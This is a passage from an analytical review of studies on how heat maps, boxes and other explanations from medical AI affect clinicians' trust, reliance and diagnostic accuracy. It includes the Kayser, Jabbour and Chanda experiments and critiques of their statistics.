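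This result rules out the claim that heat maps never help, though Hatherley and colleagues say researchers still need to find out when they do. A map can help just by showing a doctor where to look, so the result doesn't show that the radiologists understood the AI. If the red patch covers a nodule that the radiologist had missed, the advice is probably right, and if the radiologist finds nothing there, the advice is probably wrong. The radiologist can check this without knowing what the network used, so even a mixed region can be good enough. Grading a tumour is different, because the surgeon has usually found the tumour already and wants to know what kind it is. That may be why the two studies had different results, although they also differed in their images, participants and methods.

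Hatherley and colleagues also argue that critics hold AI to a higher standard than people. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and their explanations can be biased and encourage overconfidence, yet colleagues rely on them. This is a fair point against anyone who demands perfectly faithful explanations. But a doctor can question a colleague whose reason seems odd, which isn't possible with a heat map. The doctor also usually has some idea of how often that colleague is right, and supporters of validation want doctors to know the same about an AI system.

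Another argument is that false or simplified models can still help people understand something, as idealisations do in science. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which explanations helped users predict how changing a model's input would change its output. A doctor who sees colour on the metal letter might similarly predict that covering the letter would change the diagnosis. That prediction is correct if the network relies on the letter. But if Grad-CAM has highlighted the letter by mistake, the doctor has learned something false about the network, so faithfulness matters a good deal for this benefit at least.

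They also think explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions, especially when combined with information about who built the system, how its developers tried to avoid bias and how reliable it has proved. Much of the justification then comes from the kind of evidence Ghassemi and colleagues ask for.

The two sides are closer on policy than one would expect from their arguments. Babic and colleagues oppose making explanations compulsory and want trials to measure how a system performs with its users. Such a trial could give half the doctors the prediction with a heat map and the other half the prediction alone, treating the map as part of the device. On the evidence so far, a hospital might reasonably keep the map for finding lung lesions and leave it off for grading tumours.

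## Whether mismatched explanations lower trust in practice

In the few studies that address the question directly, clinicians report less trust when an explanation highlights the wrong region. The drop in trust is clear when the region is plainly irrelevant but hard to detect when the AI's reasons merely differ from the clinician's own. There is little evidence so far that lower trust changes clinicians' decisions.

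### Clinicians who disagreed with the map

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 12 UK radiographers whose job includes writing diagnostic reports on X-rays. Each assessed 18 examinations of hands, arms and shoulders, with at least two images per examination. They marked any abnormality they saw, then looked at a Grad-CAM map of each image and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 5. They then saw the AI's classification of the whole examination as "pathology" or "no pathology" and rated their trust again.

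The radiographers often disagreed with the maps. They had found an abnormality in 144 cases, and the map matched all the areas they had marked in 32 of these, some in 46 and none in 66 (45.8%). They agreed much more with the AI's diagnoses, fully with 147 of 216, partly with 46 and not at all with 23. Many of the badly placed maps therefore probably accompanied a diagnosis that the radiographer accepted, as with the pneumonia patient whose shoulder the map highlighted in red.

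The radiographers' trust was lower when they disagreed with the map. The rank correlation between trust and agreement was 0.58 for the maps and 0.37 for the diagnoses. The radiographers gave the first set of ratings before they had seen any diagnosis, when they had only the map to judge, so the difference does not necessarily mean that a bad map lowers trust more than a bad diagnosis.

The figure of 0.58 is also less reliable than it looks. Rainey and colleagues base it on 645 ratings, but their agreement question applied to only 144 cases, and they don't explain the difference. Image quality could account for part of the relationship, since the radiographers trusted the AI less when an X-ray was poor. The researchers also had no confirmed diagnoses for these patients and treated the radiographers' majority opinion as correct, so the study can't show whether trust fell in the cases where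 it should have.

Ud Din and colleagues found only one study in which explanations lowered clinicians' trust, and they attribute the drop to maps that located lesions poorly. In that study, *Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly by Radiologists?* (Gulum, Trombley and colleagues, 2024), ten radiologists looked for lesions on prostate MRI scans with several kinds of map, then rated how confident each kind made them in the network's classification. They gave lower ratings to maps that covered only part of a lesion, and complained that the maps often highlighted prostatitis (inflammation of the prostate) instead of lesions.

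The study by Gulum and colleagues shows that radiologists can react differently to different degrees of mismatch. A map that covered half a lesion made them less confident than one that covered all of it, but they thought it justified the classification just as well. "Lowered trust" is too strong a description of this result, because the ratings compare kinds of map with one another and don't measure the radiologists' trust before and after they saw a map. The radiologists also worked without seeing the network's answers, which the researchers withheld to avoid biasing them.

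### Moving the highlighted region on purpose

X-rays with badly placed maps may also differ from other X-rays in other ways, so it helps to change only the map. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) did this in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* by drawing the maps themselves. They showed 22 doctors four chest X-rays of patients with pneumonia or pneumothorax. On each one, an imaginary model had highlighted either the diseased area or an irrelevant one. A score from 0 to 1 indicated how faithfully the map described the model, and was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05).

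The doctors imagined advising a company or regulator and said how strongly they would recommend or reject each model. Han and colleagues told them every model was 97% accurate. They also said each X-ray involved a different model, so that a bad impression of one wouldn't carry over to the next.

Among doctors who had diagnosed all four X-rays correctly, trust followed the position of the colour and not the faithfulness score.

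| Highlighted region | Faithfulness score | What the doctor can infer about the model | Doctors' trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | High | It uses the right part of the image | Higher |
| Relevant | Low | Very little | Higher |
| Irrelevant | High | It probably relies on a shortcut | Lower |
| Irrelevant | Low | Very little | Lower |

The doctors trusted the model more when the colour was on the disease than when it was elsewhere, whether the score was high or low. When the score was high, this made sense, at least if a shortcut is a reason to doubt a model with a good record. When it was low, the map gave almost no information about the model, so a 97% accurate model deserved the same trust wherever the colour fell.

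This doesn't seem to be limited to doctors. Han and colleagues also taught 22 computer science students to tell male from female monarch butterflies, and the students reacted much as the doctors did with X-rays. People who lacked the relevant knowledge tended to go by the faithfulness score. The evidence for this is weaker, because some of the results were not statistically significant. The researchers also kept only the laypeople who had misclassified all four images, which someone guessing would do one time in 16.

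This is the best evidence that a mismatch can lower trust, but the conditions were artificial. Every region was obviously right or obviously wrong, so the experiment didn't test regions that were partly right. Real heat maps also don't come with a faithfulness score. A doctor who would advise a hospital against buying a model may still accept its diagnosis for a patient who clearly has pneumonia.

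### Dermatologists given reasons they recognise

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) begin the largest of these studies, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, by arguing that informed users trust an AI less when its explanations highlight irrelevant regions or regions that mix relevant and irrelevant features. Their example of a mixed region is an area containing a genuine sign of melanoma together with a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark.

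They didn't test that claim with mismatched maps, but built a system designed to avoid the problem. It looks for characteristics that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that point to melanoma. Its explanation names the characteristics and outlines where they are. Fourteen dermatologists labelled the images it learned from.

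The participants were 115 dermatologists and dermatology residents and one specialist nurse. They classified the same 15 images as melanoma or nevus (an ordinary mole) three times, at least two weeks apart. In the first round they worked alone, in the second they saw the AI's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw its explanation. In the last two rounds, they rated their trust in each of the AI's decisions from 1 to 10.

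Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised trust by 17.52%, but average trust rose only from about 6.7 in the second round to 6.95 in the third, or roughly 3.5%. The larger figure is probably an average of the percentage changes for individual images, which exaggerates increases. For example, if a clinician's trust goes from 2 to 4 on one image (up 100%) and from 4 to 2 on another (down 50%), the average change is +25%, although their average trust is unchanged.

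Some of the rise may not be due to the explanations. Everyone went through the rounds in the same order, so by the third round they had already seen each lesion twice and the AI's diagnosis once. In that round, participants also became more confident in their own diagnoses, but not significantly more accurate. Their average accuracy was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation as well.

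Trust also barely changed with the system's confidence, which might have been a useful signal. In the third round, the system indicated whether it had found strong or weak evidence for each characteristic. Average trust was 6.95 when the system was confident and 6.96 when it wasn't.

### Different reasons and different conclusions

Chanda and colleagues could measure how closely the AI's reasons matched each participant's, because participants had chosen their own reasons in the first round from the same list of characteristics as the AI. The overlap score is twice the number of shared reasons divided by the total number given by both sides. If a dermatologist chose two characteristics and the AI three, with one in common, the score would be 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4.

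When the clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, this overlap correlated only very weakly with the clinician's trust (0.087), explaining less than 1% of the variation in how the trust ratings ranked. The relationship was probably not pure chance, because it did not appear in the second-round trust ratings (−0.05), which clinicians gave before seeing the AI's reasons.

The correlation also varied by diagnosis, from 0.23 for melanoma to −0.1 for nevi. Chanda and colleagues suggest that this was because the AI usually justified a nevus diagnosis by calling the lesion a "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had used this description for most nevi, and many participants didn't agree with it. But if disagreeing with the AI's reasons lowered trust, one would expect trust to be higher when the reasons did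 overlap, and for nevi it wasn't. Another possibility is that participants had less to disagree about, since nearly all the other criteria for a nevus amount to the absence of signs of melanoma.

Agreement with the AI's diagnosis mattered far more to clinicians' trust than the explanations did. Across both rounds with the AI, average trust was 7.55 when the clinician's diagnosis matched the AI's and 4.8 when it didn't. That gap of 2.75 points is about 12 times the rise that followed the explanations. Estimating the spread of the ratings from the published confidence intervals gives a correlation of roughly 0.5 between trust and agreement.

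A doctor who already believes the patient has pneumonia may not much mind if the AI reaches the same answer for a different reason. If the AI reports pneumonia and the doctor thinks the lungs are clear, a heat map that highlights a plausible area may do little to restore trust. Similarly, the Australian intensive care staff said they could tolerate odd explanations for accurate alerts.

The data don't quite show that clinicians judge an AI by its conclusions and ignore its reasons. Clinicians gave their diagnosis after seeing the AI's, so some probably agreed with it because they already trusted it. Every reason the system could give came from a list that dermatologists had approved, so none was as bad as highlighting a shoulder in red. Dermatologists may also be used to explanations that differ from their own, since the average overlap was 0.28 between two dermatologists looking at the same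 lesion and 0.27 between a clinician and the AI.

That would reconcile this result with Han and colleagues' experiment. Doctors would lose trust when the highlighted region couldn't be relevant to the diagnosis, but a plausible reason that differs from their own would have little effect. Chanda and colleagues' test also covered only the named characteristics. They measured how closely the outlined regions matched the clinicians' own, but didn't report whether this was related to trust.

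Trusting the AI less when it disagrees is partly sensible, since the neurosurgeons' AI was right much less often in those cases. But an AI can correct a doctor's mistake only when it disagrees with the doctor, so doctors whose trust depends mainly on agreement will trust it least in the cases where it could help. A well-placed map would be most valuable in those cases, but Chanda and colleagues studied the overlap between the doctors' and the AI's reasons only where their diagnoses matched.

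### What an average effect hides

Most studies compare clinicians' trust with and without explanations, which is a different question from whether mismatched ones lower it. If $m$ is the share of explanations that look wrong, $a$ is the average change in trust when an explanation looks right and $b$ is the average change when it looks wrong, the overall change is:

$$\Delta = (1-m)\,a + m\,b$$

If a fifth of the explanations in the dermatology study looked wrong, the overall rise of 0.23 points could mean that every explanation added 0.23, or that the ones that looked right added 0.4 and the ones that looked wrong took away 0.45. A hospital would want to know which happened, but it couldn't tell from the overall figure, which is the same in both cases.

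For the same reason, a study that finds no overall change doesn't show that mismatches are harmless. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, a system that classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked without help, then saw the AI's answer on its own. Later versions added a probability for each class, the estimated location of the tumour, and finally separate areas of high and low confidence within that location. Each stage had ten images.

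Average trust in the AI's suggestions was 3.03 out of 5 when the clinicians saw only the answer, and none of the additions changed it significantly. The largest change was a fall of 0.15 with the most detailed version, which the clinicians also found harder to understand than the answer alone. The estimated location could have raised trust when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong, with the two effects cancelling out, but Rezaeian and colleagues don't report trust separately for right and wrong locations. In another small experiment from 2025, explanations made ten sonographers more confident without changing their trust or reliance.

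Studies report that explanations increase trust much more often than they report a decrease. Of the 33 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that measured trust or confidence with a dedicated instrument, 24 are listed as finding an increase, seven as mixed, one as finding no effect (Rezaeian and colleagues') and one as finding a decrease. That last one is the prostate study, which didn't really measure a decrease.

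Counting studies this way exaggerates how much is known. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and only eight at low risk (these total 52, one more than the review included). The largest low-risk study compared three kinds of explanation among 118 participants who weren't medical experts. Another surveyed 97 clinicians about Grad-CAM explanations and found high trust, but didn't test whether the explanations affected their diagnoses. The eight also include Rezaeian and colleagues' study and the neurosurgeon study, in which the maps didn't visibly add to trust.

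The studies also don't all measure the same kind of trust. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the questions researchers have used. Some measure how much clinicians trust the model, and others measure whether they trusted its help with a particular task. In one question, respondents say whether they agree that explanations increase clinicians' trust in machine decisions, which measures their opinion of explanations in general. A clinician could agree after seeing only maps that highlighted the right region.

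Ud Din and colleagues' review of 51 studies does not include the radiographer study or the dermatology study, two of the few that related trust to how well an explanation matched the clinician's own view. The review's tally is reasonable evidence that clinicians like having explanations, but it isn't enough to establish what happens when an explanation looks wrong.

### Trust ratings and decisions

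The radiographers' low trust in badly placed maps had almost no visible effect on whether they would change their diagnoses. Rainey and colleagues asked them, after they had seen all of the AI's output for an examination, whether it would make them change their original diagnosis. The radiographers said yes in two of 216 cases, maybe in 35 and no in 179. Their willingness to change was unrelated to how much they trusted the AI (correlation of about −0.01).

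Trust may still affect what radiographers do. It can make a difference only when the AI disagrees with them, and they rejected its verdict outright in just 23 cases. Even if both changes came from those cases, the radiographers gave way to the AI in less than 10% of them. A better test would include far more disagreements and look for a link between trust and switching within those alone. The radiographers were also predicting what they would do, with no patient to treat.

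The dermatologists agreed with the AI's diagnosis slightly more often when they saw explanations, for 79.5% of images compared with 77.1% without them. Their agreement with wrong diagnoses rose from 63% to 67.9%, but that increase wasn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of 11 points. There is no sign here that recognisable reasons made the clinicians more critical.

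*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which applies lessons from clinical AI to language models that display their reasoning, states that almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to advice. The shifts measured in these studies are smaller than that claim suggests, and the neurosurgeons hardly ever changed a decision after seeing a heat map.

Rezaeian and colleagues found an apparently much closer link, a correlation of 0.85 between clinicians' trust in the AI's suggestions and their agreement with them. But the clinicians rated trust and agreement one after the other, on similar scales, for the same suggestion. They may have treated the two questions as nearly the same, so the correlation may show little about whether trust leads to agreement.

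In the same study, clinicians were right about 74% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer, and about 7 percentage points less often once the display included the tumour's location. Ud Din and colleagues cite this as evidence that explanations can encourage clinicians to accept wrong advice. Yet with the most detailed display, the clinicians agreed with the AI less than before and made more mistakes, which looks more like under-reliance. Rezaeian and colleagues don't report results for right and wrong advice separately, so either reading is possible. Fatigue could also have contributed, since the detailed displays always came last.

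The six studies in the review that explicitly tested safety had much less favourable results. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. Both studies that found a benefit used formats designed to make clinicians think harder about the advice, and neither relied on an ordinary heat map.

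The most worrying prediction of the view that explanations must match clinical reasoning is that a doctor who sees one bad map will discount good advice about later patients. None of these experiments tests it. Han and colleagues deliberately prevented this effect by presenting the advice on each X-ray as coming from a different model. Rainey and colleagues had suitable data, because the same radiographers rated the same AI over 18 examinations, but they didn't report whether a badly placed map lowered trust in the AI on the next examination. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to see whether their trust became better calibrated with experience.

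## Whether clinicians can tell right advice from wrong by its explanation

Lower trust protects patients only if clinicians trust the AI less mainly when its advice is wrong. To find out whether explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong, researchers have to show them both kinds and report the results for each separately. Kayser and colleagues did this for heat maps and also had radiologists rate how medically correct each explanation was.

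### Four combinations of advice and explanation

Most of the 85 participants in Kayser and colleagues' experiment had trained or worked in the UK or Romania. They had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists, so they knew enough to disagree with the system and could still benefit from it. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with only the AI's advice, 20 with the advice and a heat map, 20 with the advice and a short written explanation, and 20 with all three. The advice was right 70% of the time in every condition. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI, so that a bad impression of one wouldn't carry over to the next, but the same network produced all the advice. To encourage effort, they doubled the pay of the most accurate fifth of participants.

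When the advice was wrong, the three radiologists still rated the explanation's correctness by judging how well the map highlighted things that would be relevant to the suggested diagnosis. Suppose the system suggests pneumonia for a patient who has a collapsed patch of lung but no pneumonia. A map highlighting the whitish patch could score well, because a doctor looking for pneumonia would look there, while a map highlighting the metal letter would score badly.

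Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median score, which gives four types of cases. They illustrate each type with an X-ray from the experiment.

| | Lower-rated explanation | Higher-rated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong | Revealing: the system wrongly suggests atelectasis | Misleading: the system wrongly suggests bleeding in the lungs |
| Advice is right | Confusing: the system correctly identifies aspiration | Convincing: the system correctly identifies pneumonia |

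In the atelectasis example, where the advice was wrong, participants who saw poor explanations were more accurate than those who saw only the advice, apparently because the explanations revealed the error. In the aspiration example, the diagnosis was correct, and poor explanations made participants less accurate. Good explanations led participants to agree with incorrect advice in the bleeding example, and accompanied a high rate of correct answers in the pneumonia example. The patient whose map highlights the metal letter would be a confusing case because the highlighted region is wrong but the patient does have pneumonia.

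### What the heat maps changed

In the confusing and misleading cases combined, participants who saw heat maps were 4.9 percentage points less accurate than those who saw the advice alone. Kayser and colleagues also report several effects of showing a heat map and a written explanation together, but these have different comparison groups and are easy to misread.

| What participants saw | Kind of case | Change in accuracy (points) | Compared with |
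|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Confusing or misleading | −4.9 | Advice alone |
| Heat map and text | Confusing or misleading | −3.9 (not quite significant) | Advice alone |
| Heat map and text | Revealing or convincing | +6.3 | Advice alone |
| Heat map and text | Revealing or convincing | +4.5 | Heat map |
| Heat map and text | Revealing or convincing | +7.1 | Text |
| Heat map and text | Revealing or convincing | +4.3 | Not stated |

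None of the gains is for heat maps alone. Kayser and colleagues estimate that accuracy in revealing and convincing cases was 76.5% with text alone. The differences in the table imply about 77% for the advice alone, 79% with a heat map and 84% with both heat map and text. A heat map alone therefore raised accuracy by only about 2 points in these cases, where it should have helped, and lowered it by nearly 5 in the others. If these estimates are right, heat maps lower accuracy overall once confusing and misleading cases exceed about 27% of the total.

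The estimates are rough, though. Across all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. Some of the separate effects are no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the benefit of combining heat maps with text in revealing and convincing cases remains significant.

The loss of 4.9 points combines two mistakes, rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice. Rejecting right advice probably contributed more. The advice was wrong for 24 of the 80 X-rays, while about 40 explanations fell in the lower-rated half. If the researchers took the median over all 80, cases of right advice with a lower-rated explanation must have outnumbered cases of wrong advice with a higher-rated one by about 16. So the harm may have been mostly under-reliance, as one would expect if doctors treated every odd map as an error.

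### Bad maps or difficult X-rays

Kayser and colleagues had the network's real output rated rather than choosing which X-rays would get good explanations, so the four kinds of case also contain different patients. A faint pneumonia may produce a badly placed heat map and also be hard for a doctor to see. Low accuracy in confusing cases would then partly reflect difficult X-rays.

The comparison with the advice alone reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Other participants judged the same pool of X-rays without explanations, but the researchers grouped the X-rays for that comparison by the average score of all three kinds of explanation instead of the heat map's own score, so the groups don't contain exactly the same images. Doctors may also be easier to sway when an X-ray is difficult, whatever the map highlights. A cleaner experiment would give every doctor the same X-ray and advice,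 and randomly assign whether the heat map highlights the opacity or the shoulder.

The radiologists gave much lower scores to explanations of wrong advice than to explanations of right advice. But a radiologist who can see that a patient has no pneumonia will find little in the image that a map of pneumonia could correctly highlight, so a low score partly reflects the radiologist's own diagnosis. The difference in scores may therefore be weaker support than it seems for the warning view, which requires mismatches to be more common when the advice is wrong, as the Bayes calculation showed. For the same reason, it may not conflict with Chapagai and colleagues' finding that the position of the colour hardly separates right advice from wrong. A junior doctor who can't tell whether the patient has pneumonia most needs the warning but can't use a diagnosis to judge the map.

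### Useful warnings without a second look

Participants did seem to use some bad heat maps as warnings. After each X-ray, they rated how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right. When they correctly rejected wrong advice, they rated heat maps as more useful the lower the radiologists had scored them. Written explanations did not show this pattern. But when participants accepted wrong advice, they tended to give higher ratings to explanations with more correct content, and those explanations may have helped to mislead them.

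Participants don't appear to have taken a second look at the X-ray when the heat map was wrong. They spent an average of 36.0 seconds on an X-ray with the advice alone and 39.6 seconds with a heat map, but whether the map was correct made no significant difference to the time. If a mismatch sent people back to the image, one would expect them to spend longer on X-rays with incorrect maps. Some participants may instead have rejected the advice as soon as they saw the map highlight an odd area. That would be quick, but it would also mean rejecting right advice when the map was wrong.

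In this experiment, participants' opinions of the AI also differed more between conditions than their behaviour did. They estimated that the AI with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although both were right equally often. They ranked heat maps last of the four conditions, slightly below having no explanation. But they agreed with the advice 67.3% of the time when they saw text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

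When the advice was wrong, participants with heat maps were 6.2 points more accurate than those with text explanations alone. This is stronger evidence against the text than for the maps, because Kayser and colleagues report no significant advantage of heat maps over the advice alone when the advice was wrong. The maps may have persuaded participants less than the text did.

### A model that looked at bones

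Kayser and colleagues used maps of mixed quality from a network trained to find disease. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a more extreme case in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They deliberately trained biased models and gave clinicians heat maps that exposed the bias. Whether clinicians can recognise wrong advice from its explanation matters for regulation, because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

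Jabbour and colleagues studied 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians reviewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. The Hospitalist reports that they assessed two patients without AI, six with AI advice and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The AI advice came from a mixture of standard and biased models. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the AI's advice and 231 to see the advice alone.

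Researchers trained one biased model to predict age and presented its output to clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia, so it gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted bones, including the collarbones and vertebrae, where low density is a sign of age. In one published example, the patient did not have pneumonia and the highlighted area was plainly outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

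Clinicians were right in 73% of their judgements without AI. The table shows the reported changes from that baseline, with the implied accuracy in brackets.

| Source of the advice | Advice alone | Advice and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (about 76%) | +4.4 points (about 77%) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (about 62%) | −9.1 points (about 64%) |

The heat maps recovered 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased advice, a recovery that was not statistically significant. The loss came mainly from lower specificity, which is the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly clear, so the biased advice mostly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that the patients didn't have.

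This result counts against the view that wrong-looking explanations are useful warnings. The map highlighted an irrelevant region, which revealed a real fault in the model, but clinicians still did worse with its advice. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such obvious maps and stop relying on the model. A developer's real heat map would rarely show a fault so clearly.

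The experiment was a web survey with no patient at risk, and the participants were younger than average for their profession. They saw only a handful of AI predictions, too few to learn what colour on the bones usually meant. Staff at a hospital that used the system for months might notice the pattern, especially if someone compared the diagnoses with patients' later outcomes.

### Why an obvious mistake did not protect clinicians

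Clinicians may not have looked closely at the heat maps. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. Jabbour and colleagues' participants also had a history, an examination and laboratory results to read. These could suggest pneumonia in an elderly patient with a cough and a raised white cell count, and the heat map would then seem like a minor detail.

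Clinicians may also have seen the colour but not understood what it meant. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The clinicians in the survey treat hospital patients and don't specialise in reading images, and The Hospitalist notes that others might have understood the maps better. To benefit from the map, a clinician had to notice the colour on the bones, realise that the model had used them, conclude that its advice was unreliable and then change the diagnosis. If, for illustration, 70% of clinicians who reach each step complete it, only about 24% complete all four, so a map that seems obvious to its designers could help very few people.

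A clinician who knows that heat maps are often blurry or misplaced might make a different mistake and dismiss colour on the collarbone as a fault in the map. That would be a reasonable habit with Grad-CAM maps from an ordinary network, but here it would lead the clinician to ignore a true warning.

Clinicians may also have noticed the problem and thought less of the model, but still let its advice influence them. Han and colleagues' doctors reported less trust after seeing such maps, but they only had to give an opinion of the model. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had to diagnose a patient with a high estimate for pneumonia in front of them, and discounting an estimate is harder than disapproving of the model that produced it. A clinician who ignores the advice still has to reach a diagnosis unaided, and unaided diagnoses in this survey were wrong about 27% of the time.

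Training might help clinicians who misread the maps, but not those who never looked at them. To find out which happened, researchers could ask participants after each case what the map had highlighted, what they thought it meant and how much they trusted the model. The published reports on the survey give accuracy but no trust ratings, so it isn't clear whether trust stayed high or fell without much effect on accuracy.

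The problem doesn't seem to be limited to clinicians who rarely read images. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps didn't reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical details. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the over-reliance can't be due only to imprecise mapping by a real method.

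Participants in Kayser and colleagues' experiment seem to have responded more to poor maps, which may be partly because of the task. They only had to decide whether one suggested finding was present, and after every X-ray they were asked whether the explanation had helped them judge the AI. The researchers included that question partly to make people engage with the explanations, and doctors in a busy hospital don't get such a reminder.

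### Boxes and example images

A good explanation might still influence clinicians who overlook a bad one. In a randomised experiment published in 2024, 220 American physicians read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. With the advice, one group saw a box around the relevant part of the X-ray. The other group saw an example X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the patient's. Three radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation to resemble those of a capable system.

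| | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with example images |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice is wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians who received wrong advice reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time, whichever explanation they saw. The boxes clearly helped more than the example images when the advice was right. When it was wrong, physicians did 2.5 points better with the example images, but that difference could easily be chance. Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment had limited power to detect a real difference.

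Taken at face value, the percentages still favour boxes when the AI is fairly accurate. Physicians were right in 586 of 774 decisions (76%) with boxes and 679 of 961 (71%) with example images. On these figures, boxes would produce more correct diagnoses unless the AI was right less than a quarter of the time. But the overall figures don't show who is harmed, so a hospital that cares especially about catching the AI's errors would look at the bottom row, where boxes showed no sign of protecting against them.

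Part of the box's advantage probably came from showing physicians where to look, as with the lung lesions in Senoner and colleagues' experiment. A rib fracture can be a thin line that is easy to miss. When the AI correctly reported one, 64% of physicians shown a box reached the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those shown an example image.

The researchers wanted to know whether physicians were checking the advice at all, so they devised a measure called "simple trust". It divides how closely a physician's final diagnosis matches the advice by the seconds spent considering that advice. Quick agreement gets a large positive score, quick disagreement gets a large negative one, and slow decisions score near zero. A physician who fully accepts a diagnosis after 10 seconds scores four times as high as one who fully accepts it after 40.

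Physicians showed more simple trust with boxes than with example images, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret high simple trust scores as reliance without verification. If so, boxes raise accuracy when the AI is right because physicians accept its advice more readily, but this also puts them at risk of accepting wrong advice.

Speed is an ambiguous sign of trust, though. A box takes less time to understand than a second X-ray that must be compared with the first. Physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with boxes and 23 on advice with example images, so the simple-trust score could be higher for boxes even if both groups checked equally carefully. A physician who looks inside the box, finds the fracture and agrees after eight seconds has still verified the advice. The accuracy figures are better evidence of over-reliance than the simple-trust scores, and they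 show a serious problem with both formats.

The type of explanation changed how often physicians were right, but it had no detectable effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt in their diagnosis. They did not seem aware of the difference, so a hospital that chose between the two types by asking physicians for their opinion could miss the effect on accuracy.

The experiment provides limited evidence about mismatched explanations because the precision of the boxes always changed with the AI's stated confidence. Advice with a confidence of 80% to 94% came with a tight box, and advice with a confidence of 65% to 79% came with a looser one. This resembles the difference between a tight heat map and a mixed region, but if physicians responded differently to the two kinds of advice, nobody could tell whether they were reacting to the box or the number. To separate these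 effects, the researchers would have had to pair some loose boxes with high confidence and some tight boxes with low confidence.

The experiment also had no group that saw the advice without an explanation. Accuracy with wrong advice might have been just as low, or lower, without a box or example image. So the experiment shows that boxes make clinicians more likely to accept advice than example images do, but it doesn't show that explanations cause over-reliance.

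### Agreement with wrong predictions

The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem for the 86% agreement rate that Ud Din and colleagues cite as evidence of harm on misclassified cases. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) reports 86% as the average over all cases, half of which the AI had classified correctly.

Bergomi and colleagues asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to assess an AI's predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed or could recover at home. Each clinician saw ten patients, and 86 of the 100 answers agreed with the AI. Only 50 of the predictions were correct, so the clinicians must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

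That is still a lot of agreement with wrong predictions, especially as the clinicians knew that some would be wrong. But a "wrong" prediction in this study was one that differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic. A patient whom those doctors sent home might reasonably have stayed in hospital, in which case agreeing with the AI would be a defensible second opinion. Two clinicians who thought aloud while answering suggested that the misclassified cases were also much harder to judge.

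The order of the cases could have raised agreement further. Bergomi and colleagues always showed the five correct predictions first, because they didn't want early mistakes to prejudice clinicians against the explanations. By the sixth patient, the clinicians had good reason to think the AI was reliable. Over-reliance could plausibly develop this way in practice, but the case order makes it difficult to attribute any over-reliance in the study to the explanations.

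Those explanations were lists of influential factors, a decision tree and a diagram of linked probabilities, all based on a table of patient data. None was a heat map. Clinicians saw all three before saying whether they agreed with the prediction. The researchers didn't record what clinicians would have decided alone, and some may already have thought the patient needed a bed. The study shows that seeing three explanations together does not make clinicians reliably reject wrong predictions, but it can't show that the explanations make clinicians accept more wrong predictions.

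### What this means for the three views

The boxes helped physicians accept right advice, which supports the view that explanations must match clinical reasoning. Kayser and colleagues' confusing cases also fit this view, since a poor explanation of right advice can lead clinicians away from the correct diagnosis. But if developers moved the colour in the atelectasis example to a more plausible area without changing the network, the explanation would mislead clinicians instead of revealing a problem.

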